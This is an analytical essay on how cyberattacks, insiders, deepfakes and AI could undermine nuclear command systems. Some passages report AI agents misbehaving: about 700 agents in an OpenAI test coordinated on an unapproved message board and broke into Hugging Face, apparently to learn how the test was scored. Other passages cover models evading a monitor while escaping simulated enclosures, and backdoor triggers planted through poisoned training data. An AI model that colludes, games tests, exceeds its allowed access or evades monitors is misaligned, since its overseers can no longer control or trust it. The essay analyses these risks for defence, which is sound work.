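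A state that doubts its command system can also change it, but several of the obvious changes make a mistaken launch easier. Launch on warning, for example, makes the state depend on sensors that an intruder might corrupt and leaves little time to check them.

Acton notes that under wider pre-delegation, a commander might mistake a local communications failure for an attack. Officers whom Daniel Ellsberg interviewed during the Cold War tended to interpret a blackout as a sign of attack. Cyber threats encourage an especially risky form of pre-delegation, because the officers who can order a launch without electronic communications are numerous and junior. A state might even remove its permissive action links for fear that hackers could use them to lock out its own crews.

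The most drastic remedy is to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its Perimeter system. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation might also help a state threaten others. They asked British respondents to imagine that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, and that Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and US intelligence confirmed that the threat was real.

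Two groups of citizens each read one version, and 117 members of parliament read both in random order.

| Respondents | Thought nuclear use more likely if automated | Less willing to defy the threat if automated | Thought an accident more likely if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
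| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by 9 points | No clear difference |

In the first group, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. For the second group, the researchers removed a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, and the difference in willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

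The results for MPs are the most interesting and the hardest to interpret. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten people. MPs became less willing to fight although they did not think nuclear use any more likely, and the researchers can only suggest why. The MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or may have thought that automation would give them a better excuse for backing down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, which is a stronger claim than their results for MPs justify.

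The experiment also concerns an aggressor rather than a state that fears decapitation. But a government could build an automated system for protection and later find it useful for blackmail. The system would also be a target for hackers, who might try to stop it from firing or to set it off.

Some remedies carry less risk. A country that tracks its own mobile launchers could stop doing so, which would leave no location data for an intruder to steal. The United States already does this with submarines on patrol, whose positions only the crew knows. Acton also proposes that presidents personally approve any cyber operation against another country's nuclear forces, and that states agree to stay out of each other's nuclear networks. Nobody could verify such an agreement in the usual way, but a state that broke it would have to expect the same in return.

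### The record of restraint

Nuclear states have had many false alarms and intrusions without launching a nuclear weapon. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan finds that cyber operations seldom escalate. Their secrecy gives governments room to de-escalate, and their intelligence value makes leaders reluctant to use them up in an attack. Stanislav Petrov and the officers at NORAD doubted what their screens showed, as one would expect of people who knew the consequences of being wrong.

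Lonergan nevertheless makes an exception for operations that threaten nuclear command, and an article in War on the Rocks replies that past caution is no guarantee. A simple calculation supports that reply. If there had been 30 serious alarms, each with a 1% risk of a launch, there would still have been a 74% chance of getting through all of them safely. Even a risk of nearly 10% per alarm would be hard to rule out. Thirty safe outcomes are reassuring about an alarm in ordinary times, but they don't show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

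There is also little evidence about the case that worries Acton. As far as is publicly known, no government has found an intruder in its nuclear command system while fighting another nuclear power. The most relevant evidence comes from a wargame with 580 players, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Some players learned that their nuclear command system was vulnerable to cyberattack or that they could attack the other side's. Fear of being vulnerable gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable players were more inclined to pre-delegate or automate control of their nuclear weapons. Players who could attack the other side's system tended to be overconfident and to fight more aggressively.

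Players in a wargame don't face death, so they may be calmer or more reckless than real leaders. If the results hold for real leaders, a frightened government is more likely to loosen its safeguards than to panic and launch, and a false alarm could then lead to a launch. The results are also evidence that fear isn't the only danger, since the players who escalated most were those who thought their attack would work.

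## Whether AI could break into command networks

Pimpale would count a few minutes' delay as a successful break-in, whereas Winter-Levy thinks an attacker has to cut every route to the forces at about the same time. Acton worries about an intruder being discovered at a bad moment, even if the intruder has achieved nothing. The capability an AI system would need therefore depends on which standard is used and on what the network consists of.

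### Old equipment and its replacements

The United States last significantly upgraded its nuclear command system in the 1980s, according to Cortino and Murphy, and put off further work after the Cold War, when its attention moved to terrorism. The system's age gives it some protection, because analogue equipment is less exposed to some modern cyberattacks, as Hays notes. Officials responsible for the warheads also told congressional auditors that today's weapons contain little vulnerable information technology because they are so old, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

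That protection is going away. Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the Air Force, described replacing the whole nuclear enterprise, including its command and communications. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years. The Space Force is developing six satellites to take over early warning, and others to carry orders. The president's new airborne command post should be ready in the mid to late 2030s, and the Navy plans to keep its current aircraft for relaying orders to submarines in service until 2038.

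Old and new equipment will work side by side for more than a decade, and Hays expects the risk to grow where the two meet. Cortino and Murphy add that the new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services that may not be proven to work in every kind of damaged network. Some of the infrastructure is commercial, and the Pentagon wants to use more commercial systems. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that new nuclear weapons not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network.

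### What an air gap stops

An air gap separates a computer system from outside networks such as the internet. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, explain that this makes an attack harder because an attacker who can't connect to the system has to get physical access to it. An AI agent that works over the internet can't get that access by itself, however good it is at finding flaws.

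Isolated equipment can still be infected, because the people who maintain it bring in files, updates and tools that can carry hostile software. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, give the best-known example as Stuxnet, which sabotaged air-gapped Iranian equipment. In 2008, somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military computer, and the infection spread to classified networks.

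An air gap also makes it hard for software that has crossed it to report what it finds or receive new instructions, so its makers need to know the target in detail beforehand. This is partly why Stuxnet took years to develop. AI might help if it let the software work out for itself what to do on arrival. But the most capable models need far more computing power than an old command post is likely to have, which favours the defender for now.

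More fundamentally, nuclear command can't be completely isolated. Warning centres have to receive satellite data and submarines have to receive orders, so an attacker who can corrupt those transmissions doesn't need to break into the computers at either end. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused false missile counts to reach bomber headquarters over the line meant to carry real ones, and an air gap around the headquarters' computers would not have stopped them.

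### The trusted base

In security engineering, a system's "trusted computing base" is every component whose failure or compromise would break the system's security rules. Avin and Amadae apply this idea to nuclear deterrence, where the rules are essentially Feaver's "always" and "never", with attack detection counted under "always".

A small base is easier to defend. Suppose it has 50 parts, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of them. The chance that at least one gives way is about 40%. Adding a single tool that the attacker has a 10% chance of compromising raises this to about 46%, which is roughly what ten more ordinary parts would do. (One compromised part doesn't necessarily stop a launch order, because most functions have backups.)

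Avin and Amadae think AI tools are likely to be the less secure kind of component. A programmer can read the rules in an ordinary program, but nobody can check learned behaviour as thoroughly. An attacker can also craft an input that looks normal but reliably makes a trained model give the wrong answer, and in 2019 researchers had found no robust fix after years of trying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop that year, where participants noted that hackers could still use prompts to make even supposedly secure models misbehave almost at once. AI tools are also most useful when they can draw on many sources of data, whereas good security practice is to have as few inputs as possible.

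Nuclear command can also depend on systems that people don't call nuclear, such as satellites that relay images, simulators that planners use to test strategies, and even the computers that bring news to officials. Satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces often get less security scrutiny because people don't think of them as nuclear. The military has been reluctant to put machine learning into the core of the command system, so it will probably arrive in these outlying systems first.

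Avin and Amadae concede that it's hard to describe a convincing path from a compromised outlying system to an unauthorised launch or the failure of a legitimate one. This is a serious weakness in the argument that infiltration could disable an arsenal. It matters less if infiltration only has to cause confusion or delay, since a planning tool that gave bad advice for ten minutes could do that without affecting the missiles.

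The US nuclear command system currently contains little modern AI. The workshop participants said that it already uses AI for early warning and signal processing, but that this is mostly older, rule-based software, and that much of the rest of the system is too old to run anything newer. They also knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add more AI.

### What official testers found

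The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) concluded, after an 18-month study by 24 members, that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Red teams, which are friendly hackers playing the enemy, had disrupted military exercises with tools that anyone could download, typically so badly that the organisers had to start again without the hacking.

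The board was more careful in its conclusions about nuclear forces, reporting a lack of testing rather than a failed test. The military regularly checked these forces for reliability, but nobody had assessed most of the systems end to end against the most capable kind of attacker. The Air Force had examined part of the problem for land-based missiles in 2007.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, drew on security tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went undetected. Some of the causes were basic, such as poor password management and unencrypted communications. Programme managers nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

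Neither document describes NC3 as it is now. The board's work predates the 2018 decision to put one commander in charge of NC3, and GAO points out that the military may have fixed a flaw by the time a weapon enters service. An ordinary exercise network is presumably easier to break into than a nuclear one. But the GAO findings are about new weapons, and the satellites, aircraft and terminals that will replace the old nuclear command equipment come from the same procurement system, so I expect them to have some of the same flaws.

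### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch officers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the land-based force, for nearly 45 minutes. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) relayed early reports of a power failure, which the Air Force denied. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who explained that one launch control centre had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot, so the crews received information they couldn't verify. Engineers suspected a part small enough to hold in one hand, or its installation, according to the Associated Press's *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*. DefenceTalk reports that the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s.

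Officials found no evidence of foul play in this incident, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon* reported, and the Air Force maintained that it could have launched the missiles throughout, because an airborne control centre can take over from the bunkers. The incident isn't evidence that anyone could disable the missiles on purpose, though people sometimes cite it as a near-hack.

The incident is some evidence of how such a fault looks to the people responsible for the missiles. It lasted forty-five minutes, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia. Guards with cameras had to go to all 50 sites to make sure the missiles were safe, which took several hours, and engineers were still working out the cause four days later. In a crisis, a government would have had to guess whether the fault was sabotage long before it knew.

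### What AI can do in 2026

The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers. The bottom two mostly exploit publicly known flaws, the middle two can discover new ones, and the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems. AI can now do work that used to distinguish the middle tiers from the bottom ones.

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Word leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws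 before they were repaired, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

AI agents can also carry out attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, which should worry anyone relying on isolation.

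These abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months. A government can run a downloaded model in secret, without a company's safeguards or monitoring.

### Why a command network is a harder target

Hugging Face is a public website and anyone can read PHP's source code, but an attacker who wants to get into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems has to find out what equipment they use, obtain a copy of the software or something close to it, and then find a way in. Avin and Amadae expect machine learning to help identify the equipment by sifting trade, budget and procurement records for clues about what a military has installed and where. It should also help find flaws once the attacker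 has a copy of the software. It helps much less with obtaining that copy, which usually takes spies.

Custom equipment adds to the attacker's difficulty, because AI models have learned about software largely from public material, and little of it covers a radio terminal that only one navy uses. But the modernisation weakens this protection. GAO notes that many US weapon systems rely on commercial and open-source software, and they inherit its flaws. If a new command post uses a commercial product, an attacker can buy the same product and have AI search it for flaws for years without touching the real network. Nobody can rehearse an attack on the whole system, as Winter-Levy points out, but an attacker could rehearse on some of its parts.

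The largest difference is the consequence of being discovered. The agents at Hugging Face could fail and try again. If each attempt on a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in and a 1 in 100 chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who ignores alarms has a 95% chance of getting in within 3,000 attempts. If the first alarm ends the operation, the chance is only about 9%, even with no limit on attempts.

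Cheaper and faster attempts would greatly help an attacker in the first case but not in the second. Against NC3, AI would have to make each attempt more skilful or quieter. If it made success ten times as likely per attempt, and alarms no more likely, the 9% chance of success would rise to 50%. There is a little evidence that AI is getting quieter. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that recent models, when told to escape from simulated enclosures, more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The trend favours the attacker, although the enclosures were deliberately weak and a nuclear network has guards and engineers watching it as well as software.

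An intruder also has to stay hidden after getting in. The Defense Science Board found that successful intrusions into military networks had often gone unnoticed for a year or more. If that were true of nuclear networks, an attacker's chance of staying hidden for a year would be higher than the 54% in the earlier example.

### Who finds the flaws first

Defenders have the same AI and easier access to the code, and they can test the real equipment without risking a war. The people who found the PHP flaws reported them.

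How much a defender gains from using AI to find flaws depends on what the attacker wants. If an attacker has secretly collected one flaw in each of five separate channels, and the defender's AI has an 80% chance of finding and removing each, the chance that at least one survives is 67%. That may be enough to cause confusion somewhere or to read some traffic. Silencing every channel would require all five to survive, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. The attacker also can't easily tell which flaws still work. This supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani on the difficulty of silencing the network and Acton on the likelihood of an intruder being present. Both figures depend on the defender's misses being independent, but a search that overlooks one kind of flaw may overlook it in every channel.

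Fixing a flaw can also take months after the defender's AI finds it. Website owners can install an update in minutes, but engineers who change the software in a launch system have to test it at length to make sure it won't block a valid order or let through an invalid one. They can't replace the hardware of a satellite in orbit at all. The Defense Science Board noted that the military has many old systems that it cannot maintain promptly, and wanted them isolated from the main network. Until a flaw is fixed, a rival's AI might find it too.

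Defenders may also be slow to get the tools. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told senators that making full use of AI would require specialists and advanced platforms that work at several levels of classification. Companies run the best models in their own data centres, where it would be unsafe to upload launch software. Downloadable models could help, since a military can run them on its own isolated machines, though they are six or seven months behind the best models.

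On present evidence, AI has probably made it easier to break into the outer parts of a nuclear command system, particularly the newer and more commercial ones. There is much less reason to think it has made silencing the whole system practical, though Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that the risk could grow once digital links replace analogue ones.

The board also believed that US deterrence would remain viable only because the top-tier attackers were a few states with a great deal to lose, and because Washington was confident that it could identify whoever was behind an attack on that scale. AI hasn't removed the need for spies and patience that kept the top tiers so small. If it did, the board's reason for confidence would no longer hold.

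### Results that outsiders can't see

A good test would have a first-rate red team attack the real command system, or a faithful copy, once with the best available AI and once without it. Outsiders would want to know how far each attempt got, how long the staff took to notice it, and how long repairs took.

US law requires a yearly assessment of whether nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can withstand cyberattack, and in 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command system. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced the *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), which will assess how well the department has reduced the risks to its most exposed systems. The public may learn little from it. The same office's *Audit of DoD Supply Chain Risk Management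 Program* (2020), which covered tampering risks in NC3 supplies, is classified, and its public page offers little beyond directions for requesting a copy. GAO withheld the names of the weapons it examined and the details of their flaws, and briefed Congress in private.

There are sound reasons not to publish security tests of command networks. A published weakness shows attackers where to look, and a published success is hard to believe without the details. Even people with clearances can't be sure that a clean result means a network is secure, because the red team may not have been good enough to break in. The Defense Science Board spent several months looking for a measure that would predict how secure a system is, and found none. Small changes can have very large effects, so a system that passes a test one year can fail it after an update.

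Nearly all the public evidence is also about the US system. Wehsener and colleagues note that this system is the best understood and probably the most advanced, and they urge more attention to countries with fewer resources for cyber defence. A small nuclear state may have simpler networks with less to hack, or it may have a few imported systems that nobody checks. Public sources don't show which is the case, and a rival with good intelligence might know better than the state itself.

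## Whether disguised people, software or machines could get inside

The best-protected parts of a nuclear command system have no connection to the internet, so an attacker needs someone or something to carry the attack in. Disguise is the obvious way past the guards. Sailors with clean records have worked for other countries, callers have convincingly imitated ministers' voices, suppliers have delivered altered equipment, and ordinary trucks have carried loads of drones. A robot that passes for an officer, which many people picture, is still speculation.

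### The Walker ring

John Walker was a US Navy radio specialist who had run the radio room of a nuclear missile submarine. In October 1967, short of money because his bar was doing badly, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with secret papers from the submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, where he was a watch officer. One was a list of the next month's settings for a Navy cipher machine. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) describes how the KGB's station chief, Boris Solomatin, recognised the list as genuine and, against normal practice, sat down with Walker for two hours. Walker sold secrets for more than 17 years, until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. By then he had recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, his brother and his son.

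Reading another navy's messages usually takes both the cipher machine and its settings. In January 1968, Walker supplied settings for a machine called the KW-7, and later that month North Korea captured a US spy ship, the *Pueblo*, with a KW-7 on board. The KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko said that Walker's information let the KGB decipher over a million messages, according to *Decade of the Spy*, part of a history of US counterintelligence. A senior KGB official had told Yurchenko that this would have been "devastating" to the United States in a war.

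Accounts differ on how much the Walker spy ring harmed US nuclear forces. Ruder (2025), in *Treasonous Tides*, a history of espionage in the US Navy, concludes that the ring could have impaired the country's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In June 1985, the Navy maintained that anything Walker had passed on about missile submarines was by then out of date and of little use to an enemy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. Smith (1997), a Navy captain, supposes in his article *Ultra and the Walker Case* that many of the messages were months old when the Soviets deciphered them. He thinks the worst damage came from what the messages taught the Soviet Navy about its own inferiority.

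The Soviets would have needed current cipher settings to read orders as they were sent, since old ones would have revealed only the Navy's habits. Walker claimed he sold mostly old settings, but few commentators believe him. Even with current settings, the Soviets would mainly have been able to listen, and learning that an order had gone out would not have stopped it. Forging a launch order would also have required the sealed codes that submarine crews check. USNI News's list of what the ring sold includes cipher settings, war plans and documents on the control of nuclear weapons, but not those codes.

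Solomatin later argued that the ring had helped prevent a nuclear war by letting Moscow see what Washington intended. If so, the reassurance was not widely shared. The KGB began Operation RYaN, its search for signs of an American first strike, in 1981, when Walker had been working for it for over 13 years. Only a handful of KGB officials knew about him.

### Why screening missed him

Walker passed the Navy's psychological screening for nuclear duty several years before he became a spy, and the screeners were probably right about him at the time. His debts and his disillusionment with the Cold War came later. When his clearance needed renewing, he forged the paperwork with a rubber stamp he had ordered from a local shop, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Job performance didn't reveal the spies either. Whitworth's supervisors gave him the highest ratings while he was photographing secrets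 for Walker.

The number of people to check also made spies harder to find. In 1985 nearly 900,000 of the million people in the Navy Department held security clearances. If ten of them were spies, and a background check caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, investigators would have to find the nine spies among about 9,000 innocent people who had been flagged. Ruder links the Walker case to this problem, since unproductive background investigations had swamped the Navy's counterintelligence staff.

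Smith thinks the existing procedures would have been adequate if people had followed them. Laura Heath, an army major who wrote a thesis on the system that broadcast operational orders to Navy ships, disagrees. In a summary reproduced in Schneier (2009), *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she writes that the system made it effectively impossible to detect or prevent a rogue insider. Too many people had access to the keys, and the audits could not have detected copying even in theory. Heath is more convincing on this point, because a photographed list is still in the safe when the auditor counts it. The Navy's rule that two people be present when staff destroyed secret papers did not help much either, because Walker could photograph the papers alone in his room.

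The Navy might also have noticed the effects. Soviet ships kept turning up in the right places to watch American exercises, and from the early 1970s a naval intelligence analyst, Rich Haver, saw signs that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have. Investigators usually blamed careless talk. Smith compares this with the German navy in the Second World War, which never accepted that the British were reading its Enigma ciphers. In both cases the organisation responsible for the ciphers was reluctant to suspect them, and replacing them everywhere would have been enormously expensive.

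Walker's former wife eventually reported him. The FBI agent who interviewed her in November 1984 noted that she had been drinking and marked the report as not worth following up. A supervisor found it a month later during a routine check of old files.

### AI as a recruiter

Walker volunteered, and the KGB was wary of volunteers because any of them might be an American trap. But a foreign service that wants someone in a particular job has to find a suitable person, make contact and persuade that person to commit treason. AI could help with each step.

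AI probably helps infiltrators most in choosing whom to approach. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, drew on interviews with 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. They warn that phones, apps and data brokers now reveal a lot about people with nuclear duties, and that AI can sort large numbers of them into groups to approach. It can then contact them through personal email, text messages or social media, where their employer won't see it. Walker, who was driving a cab and shuttling rental cars between cities for extra money, would have been easy to pick out. Counterintelligence staff could look for the same signs, and they have the advantage of knowing who holds the sensitive jobs.

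The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI model or a human. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earn cash prizes. Conversations on British policy questions typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models by about 13. Of the people who initially disagreed, 48% ended up agreeing with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups.

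The researchers also tested whether people would act, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Betraying one's country is a much bigger request than giving away a pound, and the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. A spy has to stay persuaded for years, although a chatbot could continue the conversation indefinitely. The study also covered only strangers, whereas Walker recruited people who trusted him. He had known Whitworth for about four years before raising the subject in a San Diego restaurant, and he pretended at first that the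 buyers were criminals. He also approached his daughter, who refused.

There is also a tension between persuading someone and passing for a human being. The AI models wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. An AI pretending to be an old shipmate in a chat window would have to accept that limit. It would still be roughly as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a foreign service could run thousands of copies. (In email, where nobody expects an instant reply, the disguise would cost it less.)

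If a recruiter approaches thousands of officers, some will report it. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would agree and one in 20 would tell security. The chance of recruiting someone before the first report is then about 2%. If AI chose which officers to approach so much better that one in 100 agreed, the chance would rise to about 17%. A report would harm the attacker less than an alarm in a network, because it would reveal the recruiting but not who had already accepted. It would still put the whole force on guard.

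Disguise helps the defender too. In 1983 Robert Ellis, a crewman on a submarine-hunting aircraft, offered secrets to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. An undercover FBI agent came to meet him, paid him $2,000 and arrested him on the spot. Counterintelligence agencies could use AI to pose as foreign recruiters on a large scale, and an officer who knows this has good reason to distrust any anonymous offer.

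The two-person rule would stop a recruited officer from launching a missile or working on a warhead alone. It does much less to stop them from copying a document, describing a procedure or revealing where a leader will be. A recruited insider is therefore more useful for preparing an attack than for carrying it out, unless the attacker can recruit both members of a pair.

### A familiar voice

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and left voicemails for at least two of them. According to a State Department cable obtained by CBS News (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*), the impostor was probably trying to gain access to information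 or accounts. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". A month earlier, news had broken that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, apparently with access to the contacts in her personal phone. Some of those called heard a voice like hers.

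A perfect imitation of the US president's voice would not get a missile launched, because neither the president's code card nor the crews' sealed codes depend on anyone recognising a voice. The idea of faking a voice predates modern AI and was part of the Canopy Wing plans. The protection is weaker in countries that have pre-delegated authority to commanders who may have to act on a phone call. Outsiders also know much less about how nuclear states other than the US authenticate orders.

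The codes are used only after a leader has decided. Before that, the leader relies on briefings, phone calls, images and advisers' opinions, much of which has no equivalent of the code card. The nuclear policy analyst Erin Dumbacher makes this argument in her *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025). She points to a fake video of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to lay down their weapons, and to a fake broadcast in 2023 that convinced people that Vladimir Putin had declared a full mobilisation. In an extreme case, she writes, a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear state that an opponent's first strike was under way, or an AI system supporting intelligence work could raise a false alarm about an opponent's mobilisation. She wants people to keep control of early-warning systems until engineers have solved the problems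 of invented facts and deliberate deception.

A deepfake alone seems unlikely to fool officers who can check it against the warning system. If a video showed missiles leaving their silos but satellites and radars had detected nothing, officers would have the same reason for doubt that led them to dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Dumbacher's example of a false mobilisation is less dramatic but more worrying, because no satellite can conclusively confirm it or rule it out. Fake evidence of a mobilisation could raise tensions, so that a later technical fault looked like the attack everyone was expecting.

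Officials also don't always stick to the protected channels. In March 2025, according to CBS News, the vice president, the defence secretary, Rubio and others discussed plans to strike targets in Yemen on Signal, in a group that accidentally included a journalist. A convincing fake voice would be much more dangerous among people who already do business that way.

For an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation, the more useful effect of fake voices may be the doubt they create. Once officials know that anyone's voice can be faked, they have to verify even genuine callers. That might take a minute or two, and a president deciding whether to launch before the warheads land has only 10 to 20 minutes in total. Secure lines and agreed phrases would reduce the delay, but only for people who set them up beforehand.

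### Tampered products

On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded almost simultaneously in many places, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Shaw and colleagues, who misdate the attack to October, note that the attackers had to get deep into a commercial supply chain and put explosives into ordinary products. Hezbollah's members had no reason to suspect the devices, which looked like the ones Hezbollah had ordered.

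Simplicity and dispersal, two protections that people cite for nuclear command, did not protect the pager users. Pagers are simple devices, and a single operation reached widely dispersed users because the attacker had compromised the equipment before anyone handed it out. Command posts hundreds of miles apart have the same weakness if they all use a component from one tampered batch. An attacker would not need explosives, because a part that failed on a chosen day would be enough.

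Governments try to guard against sabotaged equipment by vetting suppliers, inspecting deliveries and using equipment from different makers. Inspection is good at finding explosives but much worse at finding small changes to a chip or program. Using different makers is more reliable, but it protects less as nuclear command systems adopt more commercial products that share the same parts.

AI made no known contribution to the pager attack. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, lists "more potent supply chain attacks" among the nuclear threats that AI might bring, but doesn't describe how AI would make them more potent.

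### Hidden triggers in AI models

Attackers can also tamper with an AI model through its training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested how much of that text an attacker would have to control.

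They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text. Each added document contained a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The affected models wrote normally until they met the trigger phrase, then produced gibberish.

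The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, and the additional clean text that larger models learn from did not dilute their effect. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

A saboteur would have little reason to make a model produce gibberish, because everyone would notice it. Staff in a warning centre would treat it as a breakdown and turn to another source, perhaps losing a few minutes. The researchers chose gibberish largely because it is easy to measure during training. In other experiments, they used triggers to make a model switch from English to German and to make a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In those cases too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more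 than their share of the training data.

None of the experiments showed that a trigger could make a model give subtly bad advice, such as rating a real missile attack as a probable false alarm. None used a model close in size to today's best, so the constant number may not hold for those models. The German-language trigger also weakened as the researchers kept training on clean text. An attacker would also need the poisoned model to end up in a military system and the trigger to appear in that system's input at the right moment. Getting the trigger into the input is hard if the model reads only sealed data, and easier if it summarises news, messages or anything else an opponent can write.

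Testing is the usual safeguard, but it works badly here because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If the trigger were any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and a laboratory trying a million every second would need about four years to try them all. Controlling the training data is a better defence, but Souly and colleagues note that companies often get the data for the final stage of training from outside contractors, whom an opponent might infiltrate. A spy like Walker could tamper with that data at far less risk than he took at Norfolk.

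The best protection is still to compare the model's output with that of a system built differently. If one command post's software classified an attack as a false alarm and another's reported it as real, the staff would at least know that something was wrong. But tools from different suppliers may be built on the same underlying model, in which case they would share any hidden trigger in it. The US command system currently contains little modern AI, so this risk mainly concerns future purchases.

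### Drones under a cabin roof

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. It used 117 of them, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). In OPB's *Ukraine destroys Russian bombers with shocking barrage of drones* (2025), the head of the service says the drones travelled under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks, which parked along highways near the bases. Operators opened the roofs remotely and the drones flew out. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 2,700 miles from Ukraine.

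Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed and that drone footage showed as many as 23 hit, most of them strategic bombers. Those counts work out to one aircraft for every five to eight drones, a very good result for the attacker even on the lower count. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the attack on a fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

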